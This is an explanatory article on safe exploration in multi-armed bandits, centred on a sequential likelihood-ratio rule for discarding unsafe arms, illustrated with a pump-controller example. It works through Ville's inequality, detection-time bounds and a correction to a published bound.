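# Discarding unsafe arms in a bandit: detection time against the loss of safe arms

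## The problem: removing unsafe arms without losing the safe ones

A multi-armed bandit is a mathematical model of repeated choice under uncertainty. A learner, usually a computer program, has a fixed set of K actions, called arms after the lever of a slot machine. In each round it chooses one arm (a *pull*) and observes a random outcome. It does not know the arms' outcome distributions in advance. In the standard version, the outcome is a reward, and the learner tries to maximize its total reward.

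In the safety version, each pull returns a damage signal, which is 1 if something unsafe happened and 0 if not. Arm a causes damage with a fixed probability μₐ. A designer sets a damage limit μ, the highest acceptable damage probability. M of the K arms are unsafe, meaning that their damage probability is above μ, and the learner has to find them and stop using them. The learner doesn't know M or any of the μₐ, and has only the limit and the damage signals to work with.

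Suppose a controller can run a pump at any of several settings. Some settings occasionally trip a protective relay, which stops the pump for a few minutes. The plant can tolerate trips in 10% of runs, so μ = 0.10. A setting that trips in 20% of runs is unsafe and one that trips in 3% is safe, but the controller can only tell them apart by running them.

The problem in this form goes back to *Learning to be safe, in finite time* (Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada, 2020), which appeared at the American Control Conference. A longer journal version, *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (Castellano, Min, Bazerque and Mallada, 2021), also covers systems whose state changes with each action. IEEE Transactions on Automatic Control published it in 2023, according to the University of Pittsburgh's *Engineering Safer Machine Learning* (2023).

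The two papers use opposite conventions. In the 2020 paper, an outcome of 1 means that the pull went well, and an arm is safe if its success probability is high enough. The journal version counts damage instead, so a required success rate of 0.90 becomes a damage limit of 0.10, and a margin added to the requirement becomes a margin subtracted from the limit. Everything below is in terms of damage.

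Most other work on safe exploration begins with an action already known to be safe. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) notes that methods with no constraint violations generally assume a baseline policy that meets the constraint by a known margin, and in *Safety by Design* (2026) the learner starts from a "zero action" that is always safe. Castellano and colleagues instead suspect every arm equally at first and then narrow the set. They acknowledge that their learner will therefore cause some damage while it learns. That is tolerable if a pump stops for a few minutes, but not if an action can destroy the plant on the first attempt.

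### Two errors, and two naming conventions

The learner can err by discarding a safe arm or by keeping an unsafe one. Statisticians name such errors relative to a null hypothesis, the claim that stands until there is enough evidence against it. Castellano and colleagues take "this arm is safe" as the null hypothesis, so discarding a safe arm is a Type I error, and not having discarded an unsafe arm by a given time is a Type II error.

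Type II error is defined "at a given time" because the learner never declares an arm safe. It either discards the arm or keeps using it. Every unsafe arm therefore counts as a Type II error at the start, and the designer can influence how quickly the probability of that error falls.

The guarantee for safe arms covers only those whose damage probability is below the limit by at least a margin ε, called the slack. With a limit of 0.10 and a slack of 0.05, it covers arms whose damage probability is at most 0.05, so a setting that trips in 8% of runs is within the limit but unprotected. The designer also picks a tolerance α, the highest acceptable probability of ever discarding a protected arm, for example 0.1.

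Much recent work on statistical safety guarantees starts from the opposite null hypothesis, which swaps the Type I and Type II errors. In *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection*, Farzaneh and Simeone (2026) choose among settings of an already trained model, such as a language model's temperature (a number that controls how varied its answers are). Their null is that a setting's risk exceeds the target, so a Type I error is declaring an unreliable setting reliable, and a Type II error is turning down a reliable one. Khosravi and Huo (2026) also test an "unsafe null" in *Conformal Selective Acting*. Their running example is a hospital whose contract caps flagged answers from a clinical question-answering model at 5% of the answers released. Both papers use α for the limit on risk, which Castellano and colleagues call μ.

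The null hypothesis determines what happens while there is little evidence. If the null is "safe", an untested pump setting stays in use, and the Type I error, whose probability the designer can cap directly, is discarding a safe setting. If the null is "unsafe", the setting stays out of use until enough clean runs have cleared it, and the Type I error is letting an unsafe setting through. A reader who assumes that "Type I error at most 0.1" means the same thing in both literatures will mistake a limit on discarding safe settings for a limit on letting unsafe ones through.

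Both nulls can be tested at once. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) tests one null that the system has no failure mode and another that the auditor's strategy will eventually find one. The paper points out that finding a failure mode proves a system is not robust, but passing a targeted set of tests does not show that it is robust. Similarly, a long run of clean pulls makes a high damage probability less plausible for an arm but never rules out a small one.

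### What the learner pays while it learns

Castellano and colleagues measure harm by *exposure* (called handicap in the 2020 paper), the number of pulls spent on unsafe arms so far. Each pull of an unsafe arm adds 1, whether or not it causes damage, and damage from a safe arm adds nothing. An unsafe arm's *detection time* is the number of times the learner pulls it before discarding it. The *securing time* is the number of rounds until the learner has discarded every unsafe arm. The *conservation ratio* is the share of the protected arms that the learner still keeps.

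An invented run of the pump controller shows how these measures differ. There are five settings, A to E, with trip probabilities 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.20 and 0.30, and the controller tries them in rotation. With limit 0.10 and slack 0.05, D and E are unsafe, A and B are protected, and C is in between. Suppose the controller discards E at its 9th pull, in round 45, and D at its 16th pull, in round 73. The detection times are 9 and 16, the exposure is 25 and the securing time is 73. If the controller then wrongly discards B in round 84, the conservation ratio drops from 1 to 1/2, although the environment was already secure. The controller keeps testing the remaining settings after round 73 because it has no information about how many settings were unsafe, and so cannot determine that the environment is secure.

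The exposure of 25 is simply 9 + 16, and this holds in general. Let Nₐ(t) be the number of times the learner has pulled arm a by round t. Every round has exactly one pull, and a round adds to the exposure exactly when that pull goes to one of the unsafe arms. Counting those rounds one by one, or counting them arm by arm, gives the same total:

exposure(t) = N₁(t) + N₂(t) + … + N_M(t), with the unsafe arms numbered 1 to M.

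The expected exposure is the sum of the expected number of pulls of each unsafe arm. This holds because expectation is linear, even though the pull counts depend on each other, since pulling one arm uses a round that could have gone to another. We can therefore analyze the exposure of a learner with K arms by finding how many times, on average, it pulls a single unsafe arm before discarding it.

Securing time does not simplify as neatly, because it also counts pulls of safe arms. A learner that rarely pulls a particular unsafe arm accumulates little exposure to it but takes very long to find that it is unsafe.

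Researchers usually judge a bandit learner by its regret, the reward it gives up compared with always pulling the best arm. Regret grows without bound because a learner searching for the best arm has to keep pulling inferior ones, and the number of these pulls rises with the logarithm of the number of rounds. Exposure can stay below a constant, and Castellano and colleagues use this contrast to argue that finding out whether an arm is safe is easier than finding the best one. The comparison somewhat overstates the difference, because the two learners accept different risks. A reward learner that discarded the best arm for good would lose reward in every later round, so it cannot accept a fixed chance of doing so. When the damage limit is above zero, a safety learner does accept a fixed chance of discarding each protected arm, and this accounts for part of its advantage.

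The two papers define the safety ratio differently. The 2020 paper counts the kept arms that are safe by at least the slack, but divides by the number of all safe arms, including those safe by less than the slack. In the pump example, this ratio is at most 2/3 even if the controller never makes a mistake, so it cannot meet a guarantee of 1 − α = 0.9. The journal version fixes this by dividing by the number of protected arms alone.

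### When no damage is acceptable

Suppose first that the limit is zero, so that an arm is safe only if it never causes damage. The slack is also zero, and no arms fall between safe and unsafe. The obvious rule is to pull arms in any order and discard an arm the first time it causes damage.

This rule makes no Type I errors because a safe arm has damage probability zero, so a single damage event proves that an arm is unsafe. The conservation ratio therefore stays at 1.

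An unsafe arm lasts until its first damage. The probability that this comes at exactly the n-th pull is (1 − μₐ)ⁿ⁻¹ μₐ, that is, n − 1 clean pulls followed by a bad one. The average follows from a short argument. Call the expected number of pulls m. The first pull always happens. With probability μₐ it causes damage and the arm is gone, and with probability 1 − μₐ the learner is back where it started, with m more pulls to expect. Hence

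m = 1 + (1 − μₐ) m, which gives m = 1/μₐ.

A setting that trips in 20% of runs is discarded after 5 pulls on average. The probability that it is still in use after n pulls is the Type II error, (1 − μₐ)ⁿ, which is about 11% after 10 pulls and 3.5% after 15. This probability tends to zero as n grows, so the learner finds every unsafe arm with probability one, provided it keeps trying all the remaining arms.

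The unsafe arms that cause damage least often take the longest to discard. A setting that trips once in a hundred runs lasts 100 pulls on average and has a 5% chance of outlasting 300. Its average exposure is twenty times that of the setting at 20%, but both do the same damage because each trips exactly once before it is discarded. This distinction matters for interpreting any bound on exposure if the designer cares more about the number of trips than the number of risky runs.

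The 2020 paper notes that the average 1/μₐ depends on an unknown number and has no upper bound, so a designer cannot work out beforehand how much exposure to expect. For example, an arm that fails once in a million pulls counts as unsafe, and discarding it will take about a million pulls. Castellano and colleagues give this drawback as a reason to allow a limit above zero. Such an arm is then no longer unsafe, and they can bound the detection time by quantities that the designer chooses.

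### Why a limit above zero is harder

When the limit on damage probability is 0.10, a safe arm can also cause damage, so a single damage event doesn't prove that an arm is unsafe. An arm with a 5% damage probability is safe, but the first-damage rule would discard it after 20 pulls on average. The rule would eventually discard every safe arm with a nonzero damage probability. The learner therefore has to wait for several damage events and compare their number with the number of pulls.

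A simple rule is to pull an arm 20 times and discard it if the number of damage events reaches a chosen threshold. For a protected arm with a damage probability of 0.05 per pull and an unsafe arm with 0.20, the binomial distribution gives the following discard probabilities at different thresholds.

| Discard at this many damage events in 20 pulls | Protected arm (0.05) discarded | Unsafe arm (0.20) kept |
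|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 1% |
| 2 | 26% | 7% |
| 3 | 8% | 21% |
| 4 | 2% | 41% |

No row is good in both columns. With 20 pulls, raising the bar loses fewer safe arms but misses more unsafe ones. More pulls can reduce both errors. With 100 pulls and a bar of 11 events, the learner discards the protected arm about 1.1% of the time and keeps the unsafe one about 0.6% of the time, but it has to pull every unsafe arm 100 times. The unsafe arm here is easy to detect, because its rate of 0.20 is far above the limit. The same test keeps an arm at 0.11, which is also unsafe, about 45% of the time.

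An unsafe arm that passes a fixed batch of pulls stays for good unless the learner tests it again, but each new test risks discarding safe arms. If the learner discards any arm with at least 4 events in 20 pulls, it has a 1.6% chance per batch of discarding a protected arm whose event rate is 0.05. That chance rises to 55% over 50 batches and approaches 100% as testing continues. Zhou and colleagues note that, more generally, an analyst who checks an ordinary p-value after every observation is guaranteed to eventually reject a true null hypothesis.

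So the threshold has to limit the chance of wrongly discarding a protected arm across all checks combined, for as long as the arm remains in use. Castellano and colleagues do this with a running likelihood-ratio test on each arm. The probability that a protected arm ever crosses their threshold is at most α, while an unsafe arm crosses it with probability one. The expected number of pulls before an unsafe arm crosses is finite and grows as α shrinks.

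## The discard rule and its false-discard probability

The discard rule tests the null hypothesis that an arm's damage probability is at most μ − ε against the alternative that it is above μ.

Each claim covers a range of damage probabilities, so neither gives a single probability to test against the data. Castellano and colleagues represent each range by its edge, μ − ε for the protected arms and μ for the unsafe ones. These are the hardest cases to tell apart. With a limit μ of 0.10 and a slack ε of 0.05, the test compares an arm that causes damage in 10% of pulls with one that does so in 5%.

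### The evidence score

Damage is twice as probable if the rate is 10% as it is if the rate is 5%. A clean pull has probability 0.90 in the first case and 0.95 in the second, so it is slightly less probable at the higher rate, by a factor of 0.90/0.95, or about 0.947. The pulls are independent, so the factors multiply. After n pulls with k damage events, the likelihood ratio is

L = (μ/(μ − ε))ᵏ × ((1 − μ)/(1 − μ + ε))ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

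It tells us how many times more probable the arm's record is at damage probability μ than at μ − ε.

The evidence score Λ is the natural logarithm of L, which turns the products into sums. Each damage event adds log(μ/(μ − ε)) to the score, and each clean pull subtracts log((1 − μ + ε)/(1 − μ)). In the running example, a damage event adds 0.693 and a clean pull subtracts 0.054, so about 13 clean pulls cancel one damage event.

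The learner discards the arm as soon as Λ reaches log(1/α). For α = 0.1 the threshold is log 10, or 2.303, so at that point the record is at least ten times as probable at 10% damage as at 5%. The odds that the arm is unsafe also depend on how common unsafe arms are, which the learner doesn't know, so those odds need not be ten to one.

The complete algorithm, which Castellano and colleagues call the Relaxed Inspector, runs one such test for each arm:

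1. Put all K arms in the candidate set and give each a score of 0.
2. In each round, choose an arm from the candidate set, pull it and observe whether it causes damage.
3. Add the matching amount to that arm's score, or subtract it. The other scores stay as they are.
4. If the arm's score is now at least log(1/α), remove the arm from the candidate set for good. Go back to step 2.

The learner needs to store only one number per arm. The algorithm does not specify how to choose the next arm, and it ignores rewards. In 2020 Castellano and colleagues therefore suggested wrapping it around another learning algorithm, which searches for high rewards among the arms that remain.

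### The same rule as a line

The score depends only on the number of pulls and the number of damage events, so we can rewrite the rule as a limit on the damage count. Let λ₀ be the amount that a damage event adds and λ₁ the amount that a clean pull subtracts. The condition kλ₀ − (n − k)λ₁ ≥ log(1/α) then becomes

k ≥ (log(1/α) + λ₁n)/(λ₀ + λ₁).

In the running example this is k ≥ 3.08 + 0.0724n. Three damage events are never enough to discard an arm, even in three pulls. The learner can discard the arm at the fourth event if it comes within 12 pulls, and otherwise needs a fifth within 26 pulls or a sixth within 40. After 100 pulls the threshold is 11 events, the same as in the 100-pull test of the previous section.

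The table shows a possible history of setting D, the pump setting that trips in 20% of runs and that the controller discarded at its 16th pull. The table omits some clean pulls.

| Pull | Outcome | Damage events so far | Events needed (line) | Evidence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | clean | 0 | 3.15 | −0.054 |
| 2 | damage | 1 | 3.23 | 0.639 |
| 7 | damage | 2 | 3.59 | 1.116 |
| 11 | damage | 3 | 3.88 | 1.647 |
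| 13 | clean | 3 | 4.02 | 1.539 |
| 14 | damage | 4 | 4.09 | 2.232 |
| 15 | clean | 4 | 4.17 | 2.178 |
| 16 | damage | 5 | 4.24 | 2.871 |

The fourth damage event came at pull 14, two pulls too late to end the test. At pull 12, it would have raised the score to 2.340, above the threshold of 2.303. The score crossed the threshold at pull 16, when it rose from 2.178 to 2.871.

The tolerance α affects only the starting height of the line. With α = 0.01, the line starts at 6.16 instead of 3.08, and the earliest exit takes seven damage events within 11 pulls. The slack affects both the height and the slope. Castellano and colleagues illustrate the rule with three identical arms that fail in 20% of pulls, a limit of 0.10, a slack of 0.02 and α = 0.05. The two hypotheses are so close that a damage event adds only 0.223, and the line starts at 12.2, but all three arms still crossed it.

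The slope of the line always lies between μ − ε and μ, so an unsafe arm's damage count grows faster in the long run than the line rises and must eventually cross it. The next section covers how many pulls this takes on average.

### Why a protected arm is safe from the rule with probability 1 − α

The easiest way to prove the guarantee for protected arms is to imagine a gambler who bets against the arm.

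The gambler starts with 1 unit of money. Each damage event doubles the money and each clean pull multiplies it by 0.90/0.95, so the gambler's money always equals the likelihood ratio L. If the arm's damage probability is exactly 0.05, the average factor per pull is

0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × (0.90/0.95) = 0.10 + 0.90 = 1.

The game is fair at a damage probability of μ − ε, whatever the limit and slack, because the same cancellation makes the average factor μ + (1 − μ) = 1. If the arm is safer than that, the gambler loses money on average. For example, the average factor is 0.968 at a damage probability of 0.02.

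A process like the gambler's money is a martingale if its expected next value, given everything so far, equals its present value, and a supermartingale if the expected next value is equal or lower. Jean Ville proved in his 1939 thesis that if such a process starts at 1 and is never negative, the probability that it ever reaches a level b is at most 1/b, as *Admissible anytime-valid sequential inference must rely on nonnegative martingales* (2020) recounts. *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) gives the example that in a sequence of fair bets, the chance of ever doubling your money is at most one half.

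The proof takes only a few lines. Let the gambler stop betting once the money reaches 1/α, which is 10 in the running example. At each pull the money then either stays the same, because the gambler has stopped, or changes by a factor whose average is at most 1. The expected amount after n pulls is therefore still at most 1. In the runs where the learner has discarded the arm by then, the gambler holds at least 10, and in all other runs at least 0. Hence

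1 ≥ expected money after n pulls ≥ 10 × P(arm discarded by pull n),

so the probability of a discard by pull n is at most 1/10. This is true for every n, with the same 1/10 each time. The probability of a discard by pull n rises towards the probability that the learner ever discards the arm, so that probability is at most 1/10 as well. With 1/α in place of 10, the bound is α.

Markov's inequality would be enough if we checked the money only once, after a number of pulls fixed in advance. It implies that a nonnegative quantity with mean at most 1 is at least 10 with probability at most 1/10. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) describes Ville's result as a version of Markov's inequality that holds at all times simultaneously.

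### The proof in the original papers

Castellano and colleagues follow Wald in their proof, which sorts infinite outcome sequences by how they begin instead of using martingales. A *cylinder set* is the set of all infinite sequences that share a given beginning. They call such a set unsafe if the score first reaches the threshold at the last outcome of that beginning. The learner discards the arm at that point, whatever outcomes would have followed. The 16 outcomes of setting D define one unsafe cylinder set.

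The score can reach the threshold for the first time only once, so no sequence belongs to two unsafe cylinder sets. The probability of a discard is therefore the sum of their probabilities. Each of these beginnings is at least 1/α times as probable at damage probability μ as at μ − ε, because that is the condition for discarding. For setting D's record the factor is 17.6. Adding up all the beginnings gives

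P(discard, at damage probability μ) ≥ (1/α) × P(discard, at damage probability μ − ε).

The left side is a probability, so it can't exceed 1, and the probability of a discard at μ − ε is at most α.

This covers an arm exactly at μ − ε. This proof needs an extra step for safer arms. Every record that leads to a discard has a damage share above the slope of the line, which is 0.0724 in the running example, and so above 0.05. A record with that much damage becomes less probable as the arm's true damage probability falls from 0.05 towards 0, so each term in the sum shrinks and the total shrinks with it.

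Both proofs give the same bound, but the betting argument needs weaker assumptions. It allows the arm's damage probability to change from pull to pull, as long as that probability, given everything so far, never exceeds μ − ε. The cylinder-set proof, as the papers present it, assumes independent pulls with one fixed probability.

### Why checking after every pull does no harm

The fixed 20-pull test from the previous section eventually discards a protected arm if the learner keeps repeating it. The Relaxed Inspector checks the arm after every pull, but its total false-discard probability stays below 10%.

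The fixed test uses only the current batch, so an arm that has just passed 49 batches is as likely to fail the next one as a new arm. The evidence score instead accumulates over all pulls. For an arm with a 5% damage probability, it falls by 0.0167 per pull on average, to about −17 after 1,000 pulls. The arm would then need 28 damage events in a row to reach the threshold.

A direct calculation for an arm at exactly 5% gives a 0.2% chance that the learner has discarded it by pull 12, 1.0% by pull 26, 1.8% by pull 40 and 3.3% by pull 67. The chance keeps rising after that, but more and more slowly, towards a limit below 10%. Nearly all of the risk therefore falls early in the arm's history, when a few unlucky pulls can still outweigh the clean ones.

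The usual remedy for repeated testing is a Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error among the tests and so makes each one stricter. *A Generalisation of Ville's Inequality to Monotonic Lower Bounds and Thresholds* (2025) points out that a test based on a supermartingale doesn't need this correction. That applies to repeated tests of a single arm. With many arms, each safe arm can still be wrongly discarded with probability up to α.

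The protection also depends on never resetting the score to zero. Each reset, for instance after maintenance of the pump, would give a protected arm a new chance of up to α of being discarded. With enough resets, the learner would discard the arm almost surely, just as with the fixed test.

### Why the real error is below α

Ville's inequality gives an upper limit of 0.1 on the false-discard probability. For an arm at exactly 5% damage, the actual probability is about 0.079, according to a renewal approximation (a standard estimate of how far a random walk overshoots a threshold). The limit is higher because the proof counts the gambler's money at the time of discard as exactly 10, when it is usually more. Only a damage event can trigger a discard, and it doubles the money. In setting D, for example, the gambler held 8.8 units before the last trip and 17.6 after it.

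De la Peña, Klass and colleagues (2026), in *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values*, replace the inequality with an equation that accounts for every part of the gap. For a threshold b and any number of pulls N,

1 = b × P(discard by pull N) + V + D + R.

V is the average overshoot, counting runs without a discard as zero. D is the average amount the gambler loses because the game is unfavourable, and is zero for an arm at exactly μ − ε. R is the average money in runs where the learner still has the arm, counting all other runs as zero. For an arm at 5% after 67 pulls, the first term is 0.33, V is 0.08 and R is 0.59, which add up to 1.

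R has a second meaning, which ties the two errors together. As de la Peña and colleagues show, for a likelihood ratio it equals the probability that an arm at the higher rate is still in use. So R = 0.59 also tells us that an arm right at the 10% limit has a 59% chance of surviving 67 pulls. As the test continues, R falls to zero, leaving

P(ever discarded) = 1/(average money at discard),

where the average is over the runs in which an arm at exactly μ − ε is lost. Because the money was below 10 before the final damage event, it is below 20 afterwards. The false-discard probability for such an arm must therefore lie between 1/20 and 1/10, and the estimate of 0.079 corresponds to an average of between 12 and 13 units.

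Castellano and colleagues remark that their bounds become tight when every arm is exactly at one of the two tested values. This is only roughly true for the discard probability, where a difference of about 0.02 remains even then. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) notes that overshoot often counts as a second-order effect, and that it disappears for continuous processes, which can't jump over the threshold. In the running example, overshoot takes up a fifth of the tolerance because one damage event is such a large step.

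A designer could lower the threshold to use up the rest of the tolerance. De la Peña and colleagues try this on a test of whether a coin lands heads 60% of the time rather than 50%, with a permitted error of 5%. If the test ends after at most 150 tosses, the threshold can drop from 20 to about 13.2, and the chance of detecting the biased coin rises from 64% to 71%. But the lower threshold loses its guarantee after 150 tosses, so it would be a poor choice for a learner that never stops testing. They also describe a way to check a lower threshold that would hold forever, based on the final error exceeding the error so far by at most R/b. For the arm at 5%, the values at pull 67 show that the final error is between 0.033 and 0.092. The threshold 1/α needs no such calculation and is valid for any limit and slack.

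### When the slack approaches the limit

The first-damage rule for a limit of zero is an extreme case of the same test. If the limit stays at 0.10 and the slack increases towards 0.10, the lower of the two tested rates, μ − ε, approaches zero, and damage becomes almost impossible for a protected arm. A damage event adds log(μ/(μ − ε)), which grows without bound, while a clean pull never subtracts more than log(1/0.90), or 0.105. Castellano and colleagues conclude that when the slack reaches 0.10, a single damage event ends the test, however small α is.

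When the slack is slightly below the limit, the two rules agree only at first. With a slack of 0.0999, a damage event adds 6.91 to an arm's score, which is enough to discard the arm if its first damage event comes within its first 44 pulls. An arm with a longer clean record survives its first damage event because the clean pulls have lowered its score too far. One event is always enough only when the slack equals the limit. The rule then protects only arms that never cause damage, although the designer nominally accepts damage in 10% of pulls.

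### The difference from Wald's test

The discard rule is based on the sequential probability ratio test, which Wald (1945) developed in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*. The test stops and accepts one hypothesis when the score rises to an upper threshold, or the other when it falls to a lower one. The upper threshold is usually log((1 − β)/α) and the lower is log(β/(1 − α)), where β is the accepted probability of declaring an unsafe arm safe.

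If α and β were both 0.1, the thresholds in the running example would be 2.197 and −2.197. The test would end and declare an arm safe if its first 41 pulls were all clean. An arm that causes damage on 10% of pulls has a 1.3% chance of such a start, and the learner would then keep it permanently.

Castellano and colleagues drop the lower threshold, which is the same as setting β to zero. The upper threshold becomes log(1/α), and the lower one moves to minus infinity, where no score can reach it. The learner therefore never clears any arm, so it cannot clear an unsafe one by mistake. For a protected arm, the test goes on forever with probability at least 1 − α. This adds little work in a bandit, because the learner pulls the remaining arms anyway and each pull supplies the next observation. It would be a much bigger problem in a factory that tests items before shipping them, because a good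 item would never be cleared to ship.

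## How long an unsafe arm survives

An unsafe arm's evidence score rises in the long run, so the learner eventually discards the arm. The average number of pulls this takes depends on the score at the discard and how much the score rises per pull.

### The average number of pulls

For an arm with damage probability p, the average gain per pull is

g(p) = pλ₀ − (1 − p)λ₁,

where λ₀ is again what a damage event adds and λ₁ what a clean pull subtracts (0.693 and 0.054 in the running example). An arm exactly at the 10% limit gains 0.02065 per pull. Setting D, which trips in 20% of runs, gains 0.0954, nearly five times as much.

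At the limit, the average gain is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two tested rates,

kl(μ, μ − ε) = μ log(μ/(μ − ε)) + (1 − μ) log((1 − μ)/(1 − μ + ε)).

When an arm's damage probability is exactly at the limit μ, each pull adds a fixed amount of evidence, on average, for μ over μ − ε. Every unsafe arm has a damage probability above μ, so each pull adds more evidence on average. An arm at the limit is therefore the slowest to detect, and a designer has to plan for that case.

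Let T be the number of pulls until the learner discards the arm, and Λ_T the score at that point. Wald's identity links them:

average of Λ_T = g(p) × average of T.

The learner makes the n-th pull only if the first n − 1 pulls have not led to a discard. Whether the n-th pull happens depends only on earlier outcomes, so if it does happen, it still adds g(p) on average. The probabilities that each pull happens sum to the average of T, so the average total is g(p) times the average of T.

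The average detection time is the average final score divided by the average gain per pull. The final score is at least log(1/α), which is 2.303 for α = 0.1. It is less than 2.996, because the last damage event adds 0.693 to a score that was below 2.303. An arm at the limit therefore lasts between 111 and 145 pulls on average. A renewal approximation, the same kind of estimate that gave a false-discard probability of 0.079, gives about 123. For setting D the range is 24 to 31, and a direct calculation gives 27. The controller discarded D somewhat sooner than this by chance, at its 16th pull.

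The table gives the range of the average detection time for other tolerances.

| Tolerance α | Arm at 10% damage | Arm at 20% damage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 78 to 111 pulls | 17 to 24 pulls |
| 0.1 | 111 to 145 | 24 to 31 |
| 0.05 | 145 to 179 | 31 to 39 |
| 0.01 | 223 to 257 | 48 to 56 |
| 0.001 | 334 to 368 | 72 to 80 |

Each tenfold cut in α adds about 111 pulls to the detection time for an arm at the limit, and each halving adds about 34. Cutting α from 0.1 to 0.001 roughly triples the detection time. The method's central trade-off, between a stricter α and faster detection, is mild because the threshold grows only with the logarithm of 1/α, while the score grows in proportion to the number of pulls.

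How long an unsafe arm lasts also depends heavily on its damage probability. With α = 0.1, an arm with an 11% damage probability lasts between 82 and 107 pulls on average, and one at 30%, as in setting E, lasts between 14 and 18. The designer can't use these shorter times in a guarantee, because they depend on the unknown damage probability. Castellano and colleagues pointed this out in 2020 and stated their bound for the limit instead.

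By the same identity, the average number of damage events before the discard is p times the average detection time. This is about 12 for an arm at the limit, 5.4 for setting D and 4.6 for setting E. When no damage was acceptable, every unsafe arm caused exactly one damage event before it was discarded. With a limit of 10%, arms just above the limit took the most pulls to discard and caused the most damage events.

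### An error in the published bound

In both papers, Castellano and colleagues state that the expected detection time of an unsafe arm is at most

1 + log(1/α)/kl(μ, μ − ε).

In the running example, the bound is 112.5 pulls, about ten fewer than the renewal estimate for an arm at the limit. It is too low because one step of the proof is wrong.

The proof uses Wald's identity as above, then splits the final score into the score before the last pull, which is below log(1/α), and the gain from the last pull. Castellano and colleagues take this last gain to average g(p), the same as for an ordinary pull. The final score would then average at most log(1/α) + g(p), and dividing by g(p) gives the 1 in their bound.

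But the last pull ends the test by raising the score over the threshold, and only a damage event can raise the score. The last gain is therefore always λ₀, which is 0.693 in the example, whereas the proof uses 0.021 for an arm at the limit. Wald's identity avoids this problem because only earlier outcomes determine whether pull n takes place, although its own outcome also helps determine whether it is the last.

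We can also see the problem in the overshoot. The published bound can hold at the limit only if the overshoot averages at most 0.021, less than half of what a single clean pull subtracts, but the renewal estimate of that average is about 0.24.

An extreme setting shows the failure without approximation. With α = 0.99, a tolerance no designer would choose, the published bound is 1.5 pulls. But the learner can't discard an arm before its first damage event, which takes 10 pulls on average for an arm at the limit.

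At the other extreme, where the slack equals the limit, the divergence is infinite and the published bound falls to a single pull, whatever the tolerance. However, Castellano and colleagues show in the same paper that the test then becomes the first-damage rule, and that this rule takes 1/μₐ pulls on average. For an arm barely above the limit that is almost 10 pulls, so the paper's results contradict each other here.

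The repair is short. Count pulls only up to pull n, or up to the discard if that comes first. The score at that moment is always below log(1/α) + λ₀, so by Wald's identity the average count is below (log(1/α) + λ₀)/g(p). This is true for every n with the same right-hand side, so it is also true as n grows without bound. Since g(p) is at least kl(μ, μ − ε) for an unsafe arm,

average detection time ≤ (log(1/α) + log(μ/(μ − ε)))/kl(μ, μ − ε).

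The argument also proves that the average is finite, which we would otherwise have to assume before applying Wald's identity. The corrected bound is 145 pulls in the running example and 34 for α = 0.99. When the slack reaches the limit, the bound becomes exactly 1/μ, which agrees with the first-damage rule.

*On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests* (Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas, 2025) uses the same argument for a likelihood-ratio test on two-valued data. No observation in its example can add more than log 2 to the score, so the average stopping time is at most (log(1/α) + log 2) divided by the divergence. The pump example has the same numerator, because a trip is twice as likely at 10% damage as at 5%.

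The error makes no practical difference for most unsafe arms. At a tolerance of 0.1, the published bound fails only for arms with damage probabilities between 10% and about 10.3%. In setting D, an unsafe arm lasts 27 pulls on average, far below 112.5.

This also explains why simulations did not expose the problem. The 2020 paper has a histogram of detection times for the settings of the running example, with 1,000 arms whose failure probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 20%. The calculated average for the unsafe arms in such a mix is about 52 pulls, and the observed mean was below the bound. Arms at the limit would have an average detection time above the bound, although Castellano and colleagues write that the bound would become tight for arms exactly at the tested values.

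Their bounds on total exposure and, in the journal version, on the securing time use the same step and need the same correction. In the example, the correction adds about 33 pulls per unsafe arm. This addition doesn't depend on α, so cutting the tolerance tenfold still adds 111 pulls, and the trade-off remains logarithmic.

### A lower limit for every test

Could a cleverer rule discard unsafe arms much sooner? Take any rule at all that discards an arm at damage probability μ − ε with probability at most α, and an arm at the limit with probability one. Consider the records on which this rule discards an arm. Each of them is L times less probable at μ − ε than at μ, where L is its likelihood ratio. Summing over these records gives

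P(discard, at μ − ε) = average of 1/L at the discard, for an arm at μ.

Since 1/L equals e^(−Λ), Jensen's inequality applies: the average of e^(−Λ) is at least e raised to minus the average of Λ. The left side is at most α, so the average final score must be at least log(1/α). By Wald's identity, the average detection time at the limit is then at least

log(1/α)/kl(μ, μ − ε),

or 111.5 pulls in the running example. A rule that was faster on average would either discard protected arms too often or miss some unsafe ones.

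Agrawal and colleagues prove a much more general version of this bound. It applies to any two sets of distributions if the observations are independent and identically distributed, and it uses the divergence from the true distribution to the nearest one in the null hypothesis. In the bandit, that nearest distribution is the protected arm at μ − ε. They also prove a result for individual runs: with probability one, the ratio of detection time to log(1/α) does not stay below 1/kl along a sequence of tolerances that shrinks geometrically to zero. At a fixed tolerance, a single run can still end after as few as four pulls with α = 0.1.

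The Relaxed Inspector averages about 123 pulls at the limit, about 12 more than the minimum. Almost all of this gap arises because its false-discard probability is about 0.079, below the allowed 0.1. With 0.079 in the lower bound, the minimum is also about 123. Fischer and Ramdas (2024) explain in *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot* that a one-sided test of this kind is optimal for its actual error probability.

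Fischer and Ramdas recover part of the unused tolerance with a technique they call boosting. For the gambler in the previous section, money above 10 units is useless because the learner discards the arm at 10. They therefore cap the gambler's money at 10 units and reduce the losses on clean pulls until the game is fair again. When the gambler has 8 units, for example, a damage event multiplies the money by 1.25 instead of 2, and a clean pull multiplies it by 0.987 instead of 0.947. The average factor for an arm at 5% damage is still 1, so the same proof of the guarantee applies.

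A boosted test never stops later than the original. In simulations with normally distributed data and α = 0.05, Fischer and Ramdas saved between 3.4% and 11.8% of the observations, with larger savings for stronger signals. Their experiment with binary data, modelled on election audits, showed only a small gain because a single vote raises the gambler's money by about 10%, which leaves little overshoot to recover. In the pump example a trip doubles the money, so the overshoot can be larger, but the lower bound caps the saving at about 9% for an arm at the limit. With boosting, the gambler would have held 9.36 units instead of 9.32 after setting D's fourth trip, and the controller would still have discarded D at pull 16.

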